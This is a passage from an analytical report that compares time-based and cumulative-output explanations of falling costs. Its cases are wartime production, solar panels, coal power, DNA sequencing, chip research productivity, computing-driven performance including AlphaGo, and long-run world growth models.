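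We give more weight to the two lower rows when thinking about total cost. Labour hours can fall because a company buys more machinery, which also costs money. The aircraft industry, which was improving unusually fast, also dominates the labour data. The working paper did not correct the labour series for production before the records began, so it overstates how fast experience grew early on.

The contract price result also has weaknesses. It is based on seven series, and neither variable is statistically significant at the 5% level when both are in the regression. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer also left out the Quartermaster Corps, which bought clothing and other common goods, because its prices rose while most others fell. Manufacturers had made such goods in large quantities for years, so a war could not multiply their experience as it did for bomber makers.

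Current output had little effect once the regression included experience and time. This counts against the explanation that costs fell mainly because factories were busier, at least for these products as a group.

Different assumptions about production before the war often raise the time trend's share, but it stays below about 70% under any starting stock that the researchers consider plausible. A more worrying result came when they gave each series its own time trend. The labour result hardly changed, but the effect of experience on contract prices disappeared, although the margin of error was wide enough that the original estimate could still be right.

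### From war production to civilian goods

The wartime evidence supports Nordhaus's warning about ordinary experience curves. Leaving out the time trend raises the estimated b in all three datasets and nearly doubles it for unit costs and contract prices. For unit costs, including the trend lowers the estimated learning rate from 6.6% to 3.7%.

But the evidence also counts against the view that learning is merely a by-product of falling prices. Demand barely responded to cost during the war, yet experience had a clear effect on labour hours and unit costs. Adding a time trend changed most of the experience coefficients little in the 118 wartime labour series long enough for separate regressions, whereas in Nordhaus's own industry data it could change the coefficient by more than a factor of ten.

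The equal split between experience and time depends on how fast production grows, so it does not hold in peacetime. The contract price estimates imply an experience coefficient b of 0.106 and a time trend c of about 0.05 a year. Cumulative production grew by 0.42 a year during the war, so experience contributed about 0.045 a year, almost as much as the time trend. If a civilian industry had the same b and c but its cumulative production grew by 0.10 a year, experience would contribute about 0.01 a year, or a sixth of the total. Doubling that growth rate would make costs fall by another 0.01 a year.

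A civilian industry may not have the same b and c. Wartime factories mostly mass-produced fixed designs, whereas many civilian technologies advance through new ones. The data lacked monthly figures on research and development for each product, so some of its effect may be counted as experience and some as part of the time trend. The wartime c may also include gains that an economy can make only once, such as reorganising its factories for mass production.

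Because the effect of experience varied so much between products, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer recommend checking a product's own history before subsidising it. In peacetime that history usually has the problem Nordhaus described, because buyers respond to price and production grows steadily. The history is much more informative if demand once jumped for an outside reason, such as a subsidy in another country.

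## Breaks in the costs of solar panels, coal plants and DNA sequencing

In most industries, cumulative output has grown too steadily to show which horizontal axis works better. Solar panels, coal plants and DNA sequencing are more informative because their cost trends changed sharply, and researchers know a good deal about why.

### Solar panels

The price of solar panels has changed pace several times since 1975. Nemet (2006), in *How well does Learning-by-doing Explain Cost Reductions in a Carbon-free Energy Technology?*, averaged two worldwide price surveys and found that a watt of panel capacity cost about $74 in 1975, $25.30 in 1979 and $3.68 in 2001, in 2002 dollars. A shortage of purified silicon interrupted the decline in the mid-2000s. McNerney, Farmer and Trancik (2010), in *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future*, note that higher silicon prices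 made solar cells more expensive in 2005 and 2006. Prices then fell steeply. They had fallen nearly a hundredfold since the 1950s when Nemet wrote, and more than a thousandfold about a decade later.

Plotted against time, solar panel costs fell about 24% a year until 1979, 8% a year from then until 2001, and not at all during the worst of the shortage. A tenfold reduction over the following decade would average 21% a year, but that figure is crude because it comes from totals rounded to powers of ten.

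The slowdown around 1980 also appears when price is plotted against cumulative capacity. Nemet reports that the experience curve changed around then, so forecasters who extended the 1970s curve expected faster progress than occurred. The plateau appears on this axis too, because cumulative capacity can only rise, so a price that stays flat over time also stays flat against capacity. During the plateau, the market was growing by over 40% a year, which doubles cumulative capacity in about two years. Nemet's two surveys give learning rates of 26% and 17%, so prices should have fallen by about a fifth in that time.

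Using cumulative capacity as the horizontal axis accounts for part of the steep fall. If capacity grew by 40% a year for the whole decade, it rose 29-fold, and a tenfold price reduction is a fall of 38% per doubling. If it grew by 60% a year, the fall is 29% per doubling. Both are higher than the long-run learning rate of 23% that Lafond and colleagues found for solar modules, but the gap is proportionally much smaller than the one between 21% and 8% a year on the calendar axis.

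Some of the remaining gap comes from the price returning to its old trend line after the plateau. Suppose the true learning rate is 23%, and the price stays flat for two doublings of capacity, then returns to the old line over the next two. It has to fall by 65% during the return, or 41% per doubling. A new line fitted to those years alone would give a learning rate almost twice the true one.

The explanations for the early slowdown and the plateau have little to do with either the date or experience. In 2001 a module contained 18 grams of silicon per watt, so a rise of $50 per kilogram in the silicon price would have added $0.90 to the price per watt, which was $3.68. The break around 1980 came partly from a change in customers. Satellites took 96% of the market in 1974 and 36% in 1979, and their owners paid 2.5 times as much per watt as buyers on the ground. That shift would cut the average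 price by 37% even if no module became cheaper. Nemet calculates that changes in prices and market shares together could account for $22 of the $28 per watt that his cost model leaves unexplained in those years. Once the satellite share had shrunk, this shift could do little more to lower the average price.

The slowdown and the plateau are therefore still visible when costs are plotted against cumulative input, but part of the later fall is hidden. Forecasting a date from such a plot also requires an assumption about how fast the industry will grow. Nemet calculated that if the industry grew by 15% a year, modules would reach $0.30 per watt in 2039 with the higher learning rate and in 2067 with the lower. With growth of 40% a year, the same two curves reach that price in about 2017 and 2028.

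An experience curve may fit the data well even if the mechanism it assumes is wrong. Cumulative capacity explains 98.5% of the variation in the logarithm of module cost, but Nemet attributed 43% of the cost reduction between 1980 and 2001 to larger factories, 30% to more efficient modules and 12% to cheaper silicon. Companies built larger factories because they expected demand and could raise the money. Q-Cells, a German manufacturer, began making cells in 2001 with a 12-megawatt line and reached 50 megawatts two years later, which left little time to build up experience. The silicon savings came largely from the computer industry. A subsidy could still have reduced costs by making larger factories worthwhile, but those savings might have disappeared if demand had later collapsed. In *Solar Photovoltaics*, a later case study, Nemet concluded that no single factor explains most of the improvement.

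### Coal-fired electricity

McNerney and colleagues reconstructed the average cost of coal-fired electricity in the United States from 1882 to 2006. After adjusting for inflation, they found that it fell by 90% between 1902 and 1970 and then rose by 57% by 2006. They built up the cost of a kilowatt-hour from its physical parts:

cost = O&M + (coal price + transport) / (energy density × efficiency) + (construction cost × repayment rate) / (capacity factor × 8,760)

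O&M is operation and maintenance. Energy density is the heat in a ton of coal, and efficiency is the share of that heat that becomes electricity. The last term spreads the cost of building a plant over 30 years of loan payments. The capacity factor is a plant's actual output as a share of what it would produce at full power for all 8,760 hours of the year.

The table gives each part's contribution to the change in total cost, in cents per kilowatt-hour at 2006 prices.

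| Part of the cost | 1902–1970 | 1970–2006 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thermal efficiency | −15.04 | +0.02 |
| Capacity factor | −7.03 | −0.08 |
| Construction cost | −3.38 | +1.54 |
| Operation and maintenance | −2.94 | +0.17 |
| Transport of coal | −0.71 | −0.29 |
| Interest rate | +0.20 | +0.24 |
| Coal price | +0.65 | −0.09 |
| Energy density of coal | +1.01 | +0.25 |
| Total | −27.24 | +1.76 |

Plotted against time, total cost has an obvious kink around 1970, but its components changed at different times. Efficiency had stopped improving by the early 1960s. Construction costs turned upward around 1970 and had doubled by 1987. Coal prices jumped in 1973–74, after the oil embargo and in anticipation of a miners' strike, and fuel costs per kilowatt-hour rose by 70% between 1970 and 1974.

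The apparent cause of the rise in the cost of coal-fired electricity depends on the period studied. Between 1968 and 1978, coal prices alone raised the cost by 64%, about half of the total increase. By 2006 coal prices had come back down, and construction accounted for 87.5% of the rise since 1970.

McNerney and colleagues also plotted construction cost against the number of coal units built and against total installed capacity. Both totals kept rising after 1970, so the upturn in cost is just as clear on these charts. An experience curve with a constant positive learning rate cannot produce this upturn.

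The construction data for coal plants have a gap from 1988 to 1999. On a time axis, the points after the gap stand well apart from those before it, but against cumulative units or capacity, the two groups join up. McNerney and colleagues consider this consistent with the idea that costs follow experience more closely than time. The support is modest, since the same charts show two decades in which costs rose as experience increased.

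Neither trend's explanation fits what happened after 1970. New laws required utilities to clean their exhaust gases, and Joskow and Rose, two economists who studied plants built between 1960 and 1980, estimated that sulphur scrubbers added about 15% to the cost of a plant and cooling towers about 6%. New units also became smaller. By a rough calculation, that change alone would have raised construction cost per kilowatt by 41% between 1970 and 1989, though the estimated effect of size varies widely between regressions. Construction also took longer. Joskow and Rose still found a large increase they could not explain.

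Pollution controls made coal plants cleaner, but cost per kilowatt doesn't measure that benefit. McNerney and colleagues compare the change in plants with Ford's Model T, whose price followed an experience curve until Ford replaced it with better and more expensive cars. Part of the break in coal plant costs therefore comes from plotting two different products as if they were the same, and changing the horizontal axis cannot fix this.

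The fuel part of the cost had a different limit, the efficiency of the plants. A typical modern steam cycle could convert at most about 46% of the heat into electricity. Losses in the boiler, turbine and other equipment take away about 30% of that, leaving roughly the 32–34% that American plants had averaged for 50 years. The first plants converted less than 3%, so the industry had already made a tenfold improvement that it could not repeat. Raising efficiency from 33% to 43% would cut fuel cost by only 23%.

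Once efficiency stopped improving, most of the remaining changes in fuel cost came from the price of coal. McNerney and colleagues could not statistically distinguish that price from a random walk with no long-term trend, as they would expect of a traded commodity. They conclude that coal prices set a fluctuating floor under the cost of coal-fired electricity. Extending a falling cost trend is risky on either axis when such a commodity makes up much of the cost.

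### DNA sequencing

The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) has tracked what its sequencing centres spend to read a megabase, which is a million letters of DNA. The data come from Sanger sequencing, the method used for the first human genome, until October 2007 and from second-generation machines starting in January 2008. The cost per megabase fell from $5,292 in September 2001 to $397 in October 2007, then to $3.81 a year later and about 9 cents by October 2011. In May 2022 it was 0.6 cents.

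Wetterstrand and LoTempio, in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, give the centres' cumulative output for the same dates, so cost can be plotted against either calendar time or cumulative output. The rates below are calculated from the values at the first and last date of each period, not taken from a regression or a published fit. The dates that divide the periods were chosen after seeing the data.

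| Period | Fall in cost per year | Growth in cumulative output over the period | Fall in cost per doubling of output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2001 – October 2007 | 35% | 35-fold | 40% |
| October 2007 – October 2008 | 99% | 5.8-fold | 84% |
| October 2008 – October 2011 | 72% | 150-fold | 41% |
| October 2011 – April 2015 | 16% | 3.9-fold | 27% |
| April 2015 – May 2022 | 25% | 10-fold | 45% |

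Plotted against time, the cost of DNA sequencing fell far faster in the four years after the switch than it had before, and then the decline slowed abruptly. Grant reported at the time, in *Price Drop for Sequencing Slows*, that the cost had risen for part of 2012.

When cost is plotted against cumulative output, the break lasts only one year. Cost dropped to between a twentieth and a thirtieth of what the old curve predicted, then fell by 41% with each doubling of cumulative output, almost the same rate as before the switch. Plotting against output therefore turns a long change in slope into a sudden change in level. It also makes the slowdown after 2011 look milder, because output was growing much more slowly by then.

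The 40% learning rate before the switch depends somewhat on output from before the count began. It rises to 47% if the centres had already produced 18,000 megabases by then, enough to cover a human genome six times. The later figures barely change, because the uncounted output is tiny compared with the totals from 2008 onward.

The size of the drop also depends on whether the vertical axis shows cost per megabase or cost per genome. The new machines read DNA in shorter pieces, so assembling a genome takes more data. NHGRI assumed that Sanger sequencing had to cover a genome 6 times and that most second-generation machines had to cover it 30 times. Between October 2007 and October 2008, the cost of a megabase therefore fell by a factor of 104, but the estimated cost of a human genome fell by a factor of only 21. The break in level is a smaller factor per genome, about four to six. The series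 switches sequencing methods between one quarterly report and the next, which makes the kink sharper in the data than it was in the laboratories.

The institute's spending suggests that output grew because sequencing became cheaper, not that experience drove costs down at a steady rate with one jump in the middle. Multiplying each quarter's output by its cost gives about $12 million for the quarter ending in October 2007 and $9 million for the one ending in October 2011. The centres' quarterly spending therefore fell, while their cumulative output grew almost 900-fold.

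If spending is constant, output doubles whenever cost halves. Once output has been growing steadily for some time, cumulative output grows at the same rate, and the chart shows cost falling 50% per doubling of cumulative output, whatever made sequencing cheaper. This is an extreme case of Nordhaus's objection that falling costs can create an experience curve by raising production. The measured rates of 40–45% are not far from 50%.

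The one-year drop has a similar explanation. In the year after the switch, quarterly output grew 52-fold, but cumulative output grew less than sixfold because it responds slowly to a surge. Measured against quarterly output, cost fell 56% per doubling that year, close to the rate that constant spending would produce on its own, and the break mostly disappears.

The same circularity makes forecasts on the input axis look better than they are. Extending the 2008–2011 experience curve to the output reached by May 2022 gives a cost of $470 per genome, close to the reported $562. Extending the yearly rate from the same three years gives about one cent. But nobody in 2011 knew the future output, and anyone who did could have calculated the future cost from the budget.

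The time axis is more useful here because it dates the acceleration to a change of method with a known origin. In 2004, NHGRI awarded the first grants of a programme to develop new sequencing technologies, initially aiming to reduce the cost of sequencing a human genome to $100,000 within five years. The estimated cost was $108,065 in July 2009 and $70,333 that October. Accumulated output of Sanger sequences did not produce the new machines, although the centres' skill in running these machines probably contributed to the later savings. The acceleration would still be clear if the input axis showed the centres' spending instead of their output, because spending did not accelerate.

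### Fitting a learning rate to each period

The sequencing table contains five learning rates for one technology, ranging from 27% to 84%. A chart that joins such segments, called a piecewise experience curve, reasonably describes a technology that has gone through distinct phases. Some researchers have tried to connect the phases to policy. Wei, Smith and Sohn (2017), in *Non-constant learning rates in retrospective experience curve analyses*, studied electronic and magnetic ballasts (devices that regulate the current in a lamp), compact and general-service fluorescent lamps, stationary fuel cells, and the installed price of home solar systems. Five of the six curves bent downward, meaning that each doubling of cumulative output cut cost by a larger percentage than before. Wei and colleagues believe government programmes to spread the technologies contributed to the change "to some degree"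 in all five.

A programme could plausibly have this effect, because a purchasing standard or subsidy can lead manufacturers to redesign a product or build a larger factory, and the savings may exceed those from ordinary production experience. If so, a forecast based on the old learning rate would underestimate the programme's savings.

However, a piecewise curve can be fitted to almost anything. With a new segment after every second point, it passes through all the data. A piecewise fit would give coal plants a negative learning rate after 1970, which restates the rise in cost without explaining it. Nemet also objects that the experience curve offers no way to predict when the learning rate will change. The first few data points for a new technology may suggest a fast rate, and governments often have to decide whether to support the technology before anyone can tell if the rate will last.

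The match between bends and deployment programmes is limited evidence that the programmes caused the bends. An earlier version of the study covers eight technologies and describes all of them as having a known history of state and federal deployment programmes. Without similar technologies that had no programme, it is hard to tell how often a bend would have appeared anyway. Governments may also choose to support technologies that are about to improve.

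Some downward bends come from using cumulative output as the axis, either because early output is missing from the count or because output growth stalls. The end of the sequencing record shows an extreme stall. Between November 2020 and May 2022, cumulative output at the institute's centres grew by only 3.5%, while the estimated cost of a genome fell by 13%. Those figures would imply a learning rate of 94%. More likely, the centres had almost stopped adding to the count while the rest of the industry kept improving.

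Curves do not always bend downward, either. *Cost Estimating Using a New Learning Curve Theory for Non-Constant Production Rates* used production data from 169 US defence products to test a formula in which the learning rate shrinks as output grows, and the formula systematically reduced the error. Some studies find that learning speeds up and others find that it slows down, so a bend in either direction will match some existing account.

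A second learning rate therefore has to pass the same tests as any other break, including forecasts of unseen data. For solar modules, a segment fitted only to the years just after the silicon shortage would probably forecast badly, because prices fell unusually fast while they were returning to the trend line, and that extra decline could not continue once they reached it.

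## Computing: a steady trend over time with changing inputs

Solar panels, coal plants and DNA sequencing all show obvious changes of pace when plotted against time, but computer chips do not. From the early 1970s, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for more than four decades, while the research behind that steady trend grew many times over.

### Chip density and research effort

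Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured how much research it took to keep chip density growing. They define

research productivity = yearly growth rate of density / number of effective researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" sets the growth rate at a constant 35% a year in natural logarithms. To count researchers, it adds up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers and divides each year's total by the average income of male graduates. This gives the number of skilled people the money could have hired, so less talented staff hired at lower pay count for less.

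The number of effective researchers increased 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Since density kept growing at the same rate, research productivity fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year, halving about every ten years. The 2020 journal version keeps the 18-fold figure. Many economic models assume that a fixed number of researchers can sustain a fixed rate of growth. If that had been true of chips, density would have been growing 18 times as fast in 2014 as in 1971.

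None of this is visible on a time axis, and an input axis shows it only on some scales. Suppose effort grew at a constant rate from 1 unit a year in 1971 to 18 units a year in 2014, for a total of about 253 units. The first half of that total produced nearly 17 doublings of density, and the second half, spent from about mid-2004 on, produced fewer than 5. The line therefore flattens a great deal on an ordinary scale of cumulative effort. On a logarithmic scale of yearly effort it is straight again, because effort and density both grew exponentially. Each tenfold increase in yearly effort went with 0.347/0.067 = 5.2 factors of ten in density throughout the period. Research productivity therefore fell gradually, without a structural break.

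The ratio also does not measure what researchers contribute. If chips had improved by 35% a year for reasons unrelated to research staff size, an 18-fold increase in staff would still have cut the ratio by a factor of 18. Sahal's identity applies to research effort as well as to production.

Bloom and colleagues do favour a causal explanation, in which each improvement makes the next one harder to find:

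growth rate of A = α·A^(−β)·S

Here A is chip density, S is the number of effective researchers, α is a constant, and β measures how quickly improvements get harder. Steady growth requires S to grow at β times the growth rate of A, so β is about 0.07/0.35 = 0.2. They estimate a β of 3.4 for the US economy as a whole, so diminishing returns are unusually mild for chips. Research productivity fell fast in this industry because firms expanded research so quickly.

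If research (S) stops growing, the equation and the time trend give different forecasts. Under the equation, the growth rate halves after 1/(β × 0.35) years, or about 14. The equation predicts five doublings of density in that period, whereas the time trend predicts seven.

### How much depends on the counting

The 18-fold figure is one of six that Bloom and colleagues report, depending on whose research they count.

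| Research counted | Fall in research productivity, 1971–2014 | Average yearly change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 18-fold | −6.8% |
| Narrow: each firm's spending weighted by the semiconductor share of its patents | 8-fold | −4.8% |
| Narrow, with less weight on conglomerates and newer specialist firms | 11-fold | −5.6% |
| Broad, with less weight on the same firms | 26-fold | −7.6% |
| Intel only | 347-fold | −13.6% |
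| Intel and AMD | 352-fold | −13.6% |

The last two rows do not represent the industry well. Intel accounted for only 0.4% of the research total in 1971, so its own count mostly reflects the company's growth from small to large.

The blog Nintil re-estimated the effort using only the chip manufacturer TSMC and its equipment suppliers, which work on fitting more transistors into a given space and do not design processors. Their spending rose 15-fold between 1995 and 2015, or 8.1-fold after dividing by wages. Nintil compares this figure with the narrow estimate of 8 and concludes that the original result stands. But the new figure covers 20 years rather than 43, so it implies that research productivity fell by about 10% a year, faster than in the baseline. Some of that decline probably reflects TSMC's expansion, as with Intel.

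Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, show how further adjustments could reverse the finding. They start from the narrow count, an 8-fold increase in relevant researchers. If half of today's semiconductor patents have nothing to do with transistor density, the increase is 4-fold. If the most gifted engineers have left for software and the average researcher now has a quarter as many ideas, the increase disappears. If older and more bureaucratic companies also make it twice as hard to get an idea into production, chip ideas have become easier to find. The narrow count comes from data, but the other three factors are assumptions, and Guzey and colleagues think it implausible that the research needed per doubling stayed constant. Still, the exercise shows that a few unmeasured factors of two to four can matter as much as the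 headline number.

A related objection is that the definition implies twice as many researchers should produce twice as many ideas, although some will duplicate each other's work. Bloom and colleagues checked this by replacing S with S^λ and setting λ to 3/4. This reduces the yearly decline from 6.8% to 5.1% and the total decline to about 9-fold. With the same exponent, the total decline would be nearly 5-fold using the narrow count. No positive λ eliminates the decline, because any positive power of 18 is greater than 1.

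Guzey and colleagues also question what counts as an idea. Bloom and colleagues assume that each idea raises density by a fixed percentage. If each idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, idea output was more than a million times higher in 2014 than in 1971, and research productivity rose about 64,000-fold. The transistor counts are consistent with both definitions. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that ideas have no natural unit, and say a more accurate title for their paper might have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

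That was also the main point of their reply in September 2021. They wrote that anyone who rejects the finding has to believe that the worldwide number of equally good researchers working on Moore's law was the same in 1975 and 2005. They added that exponential growth is clearly getting harder where growth is only linear despite rising effort. The reply is convincing for that narrower claim, and Guzey and colleagues concede that the definition of an idea is irrelevant to it. But the reply does not support the number 18, which could easily be half as large, or the paper's title in its everyday meaning.

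### A false break in chip prices

Chip prices appear to have had two breaks. Aizcorbe, Oliner and Sichel documented a faster decline in the 1990s. Official figures later showed prices falling much more slowly, as if progress had stalled, but Byrne, Oliner and Sichel attributed most of this slowdown to how statisticians measured prices. The official index compared each chip model's price with its price in the previous period. Intel used to cut the prices of older chips when better ones came out, but it largely stopped doing so in the mid-2000s.

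For example, suppose a company launches a chip every year that is twice as fast as the last one, always at $300. If it also cuts the previous chip to $150, an index that follows individual models correctly falls by 50% a year. If the company then starts leaving the previous chip at $300 until it goes out of production, the index stops falling, although buyers still get twice the speed for their money every year.

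This error would not be apparent from the three plots. Price would show the same kink against time and against input while input growth stayed steady, so an analyst would wrongly conclude that the return on input or input-independent progress had collapsed. The analyst could detect the mistake only with a separate measure of what buyers get, such as speed per dollar. If the analyst also used the faulty index to convert computer spending into quantities of computing, the values on the horizontal axis would also be wrong.

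General price indexes can also fit particular machines badly. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, compared several published indexes with the actual costs of chess and Go computers and found that none fitted even approximately. In their main analysis, they measured the input in units of computing rather than dollars.

### What more computing power buys

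Thompson and colleagues collected historical records of performance and computing power in five fields and, for each field, fitted performance against the base-10 logarithm of computing power. They then repeated the analysis using changes between consecutive observations, to guard against a spurious correlation between two rising series.

| Field and measure | Gain from ten times the computing power | Variation explained | Gain estimated from changes | Variation in changes explained |
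| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess, Elo rating | 242 points | 88% | 93 points | 3% |
| Go, Elo rating | 246 points | 49% | 209 points | 24% |
| Weather, error of 3-day temperature forecast | 0.33°F less | 94% | 0.21°F less | 37% |
| Protein folding, accuracy from 0 to 100 | 6.7 points | 87% | 7.5 points | 95% |
| Oil, BP's success rate in exploratory offshore drilling | 43 percentage points | 85% | 22 percentage points | 18% |

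The Elo rating measures playing strength, and a player with a 200-point lead wins about three games out of four. The protein results are based on only five systems. For oil, drilling gets harder as companies use up the easy sites, so Thompson and colleagues first removed the time trend. The 85% refers to the variation that remained. They had planned to study four oil companies but had usable data for only one.

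They summarise the third column as showing that computing power explains 49–94% of the improvement. This is too strong, because the column gives the share of variation that moves together with computing power. The fitted slopes also estimate b + c/g rather than b alone. Chess programs gained 37.6 points a year while the logarithm of their computing power rose by 0.14 a year. The ratio is 269 points per tenfold increase in computing power, close to the fitted 242, and it would have been the same if better algorithms had produced all of the gain.

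The estimates from changes are less affected by this problem, and most of them are lower. For weather forecasts four to seven days ahead, computing power explains 73–92% of the variation in levels but at most 8% of the variation in changes. The estimates from changes may be too low, however, because programmers need time to make use of a new machine and errors in the computing data flatten the estimated slope.

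Experiments that change only the hardware are better evidence. Engineers planning Deep Blue, the IBM machine that later beat the world chess champion, expected about 200 points from each tenfold increase in speed. At that rate, computing power accounted for 200 × 0.14 = 28 of the 37.6 points gained each year, or three quarters. The estimate from changes gives about a third, and the fitted slope gives nine tenths. Algorithms clearly contributed too. One study cited by Thompson and colleagues found that a modern chess program could have played at champion level on an ordinary 1994 computer. Thompson and colleagues measure computing power for chess in positions examined per second, so some software improvements count as hardware gains.

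Protein-folding predictions improved less with extra computation when the program stayed the same. The group behind Rosetta@home, which runs on volunteers' computers, tested its software with increasing amounts of computation. On the hardest problems, each tenfold increase raised the score by 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.3 points out of 100, according to the regression table, but by 3% according to the accompanying text. Either figure is less than half of the 6.7 points in the historical data. Other programs may make better use of extra computation, but much of the historical slope probably comes from new methods that happened to use larger computers.

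The evidence of causation is stronger for weather forecasting, because the US weather agency tests whether longer calculations improve its forecasts before it asks for new machines. The average error of its three-day forecasts fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017. The logarithm of computing power grew by 0.18 a year, so the estimate from changes implies that computing accounts for 0.21 × 0.18 × 45 = 1.7°F of the 2.8°F decline.

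In all these fields, a steady gain requires a steady percentage increase in computing power. Falling hardware prices long made much of that growth affordable, and Thompson and colleagues expect progress to become less affordable as prices fall more slowly. Computing power can grow even while budgets shrink, as it did in chess. The cost of the leading chess computers peaked with Deep Blue in 1996–97 and then fell, while their ratings kept rising. If ratings were plotted against yearly hardware spending, the later points would move to the left, as if less input produced better play.

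### AlphaGo

In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat the European Go champion Fan Hui 5–0. It was the first program to beat a professional without a handicap. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1. Some observers thought AlphaGo had arrived at least a decade ahead of the trend.

Brundage disagreed in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, written just before the match against Lee. Judged by date alone, AlphaGo was perhaps a few years early. But DeepMind had put far more hardware, data and effort into Go than the small teams behind earlier programs, and Brundage thought it unclear whether AlphaGo had departed from a trend that accounted for these inputs. *Performance Trends in AI* (2017) likewise notes that AlphaGo used much more hardware and data, and that the earlier programs in the comparison did not use deep learning or graphics processors.

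The slope for Go offers a rough test of Brundage's view. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* warns that its data mix very different machines. Programs at one event in November 2014 ran on two-core laptops, whereas AlphaGo used 1,202 processors against Fan Hui. If each processor counts as one core, that is a 600-fold increase, or 2.78 factors of ten. At 246 points per factor of ten, the increase would add about 680 points. Go programs had gained 84 points a year on average, so the hardware alone could put AlphaGo about eight years ahead on a time axis. This strongly supports Brundage, although the laptops make the contrast unusually large.

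But AlphaGo's lead was larger than that. It won 99.8% of its games against other programs, which corresponds to about 1,080 points by the usual Elo formula, or 13 years of average progress. Hardware alone would explain this lead only if computing power had increased 24,000-fold. The 600-fold increase leaves 400 points, or nearly five years of progress, unexplained. The true remainder may be larger, because a version of AlphaGo running on a single machine achieved the 99.8%, or smaller, because the calculation leaves out that machine's graphics processors. Thompson and colleagues also converted their ratings from human Go ranks, so their points are not exactly equivalent to those calculated from AlphaGo's win rate.

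Direct evidence also shows that hardware was not enough. MoGo, then a leading program, ran on supercomputers in 2008, but no program beat a professional on equal terms until seven years later. AlphaGo's neural networks could match the best earlier programs without looking ahead, while those programs simulated thousands of games. Training the networks took a great deal of computation, which a count of the processors used in a match leaves out. Including it would move AlphaGo further right on the input axis and shrink the remaining jump.

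A remainder of 400 points is also hard to distinguish from ordinary variation, because programs in the Go data typically lie about 400 points from the fitted line. AlphaGo would therefore be unremarkable on the input axis even if its method was a real advance. The older part of the trend is uncertain too. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* cites a warning from the Go programmer David Fotland that early ratings are poor because programs rarely entered human tournaments. Brundage was right that hardware accounts for much of the apparent jump, but we cannot tell from these data whether it accounts for all of it. A better test would run AlphaGo and its predecessors on identical machines and report the training computation separately.

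## World output: growth regimes over time or growth driven by population

Nobody can rerun world history with half the population, the way engineers can run an old Go program on a new machine to see how much the hardware contributes. The historical record is also hard to interpret because the main input, people, depends on the output. For most of history, better technology fed more people, who may in turn have produced better technology. Growth looks like a few long regimes with accelerations between them when plotted against time, but much of the same record looks like one continuous relation when plotted against population.

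### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) fitted curves to 54 estimates of world output, the earliest for two million BC. Most of the estimates come from DeLong (1998), who built them largely from population figures. Hanson treated output as a combination of "modes", each growing at its own constant rate. A fast mode can exist for a long time before it is large enough to affect the total.

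He tried two versions. One adds up four exponentials, and the other combines three in a more flexible way.

| Mode | Doubling time, four modes | Becomes the largest | Doubling time, three modes | Becomes the largest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | – | – |
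| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Hanson could not find a natural interpretation for the mode with the 58-year doubling time. It seems to be there only because a plain sum switches too quickly from farming to industry. In the second version he therefore combined an old mode X and a new mode Z as

output = (X^q + Z^q)^(1/q)

where q sets how sudden the transition is. The growth rate of output is then a weighted average of the two modes' growth rates, and the new mode's weight is Z^q / (X^q + Z^q). With a large q, the weight jumps from near 0 to near 1 as soon as Z overtakes X. With a small q, it creeps up.

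Hanson estimated q at 2.4 for the farming transition and 0.094 for the industrial one. By these figures, the weight of farming took about 2,400 years to rise from 10% to 90%, which is less than three doublings at farming's growth rate. The weight of industry takes about 430 years, or 68 doublings at industry's growth rate, and reaches 90% only in the 2230s. Hanson explains the difference by suggesting that farming competed with hunting for land and labour, whereas industry and farming helped each other.

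The three-mode version has an average error of 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity at a finite date (2004 in this case). But Hanson's version has eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has at most three, so the closer fit is unsurprising. Hanson also extrapolates that if another transition speeds up growth as much as earlier ones did, output would double every one to two weeks, and that this change could come within a century. In the abstract of the December 2000 revision, Hanson writes that the data suggest this only "weakly", which is fair for a forecast based on so few transitions.

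### Kremer's hyperbola

*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) explained the acceleration without separate growth modes. An invention costs the same to make however many people use it, so a larger population should produce more inventions for everyone. With a fixed amount of land, output is A·P^α, where A is the level of technology, P is the population, and α is less than 1 because each extra worker on the same land adds less output. Income per person is therefore A·P^(α−1).

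Kremer then made two assumptions. The first comes from Thomas Malthus: population rises until income per person is back at a fixed subsistence level, so P is proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). If α is 2/3, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people. The second is that each person is equally likely to invent something, whatever the size of the population, so technology grows at a rate ρ·P. Together they give

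growth rate of P = ρ·P / (1 − α) = k·P

dP/dt = k·P²

Dividing by P² and integrating from a starting population P₀ gives

1/P₀ − 1/P = k·t

P = 1 / (1/P₀ − k·t)

This is a hyperbola. The denominator reaches zero at t* = 1/(k·P₀), when population would become infinite. Each doubling takes 1/(2·k·P) years, half as long as the one before.

Kremer's regressions give a k of about 0.005 a year per billion people, so each billion adds half a percentage point to annual growth. The hyperbola in the table extends forwards and backwards from 1 billion people in 1800.

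| Year | Population in the model | Growth per year | Years to the next doubling | Population in Kremer's data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 400 | 0.125 billion | 0.06% | 800 | 0.19 billion |
| 1200 | 0.25 billion | 0.13% | 400 | 0.36 billion |
| 1600 | 0.5 billion | 0.25% | 200 | 0.55 billion |
| 1800 | 1 billion | 0.5% | 100 | 0.90 billion |
| 1900 | 2 billion | 1% | 50 | 1.63 billion |
| 1950 | 4 billion | 2% | 25 | 2.52 billion |

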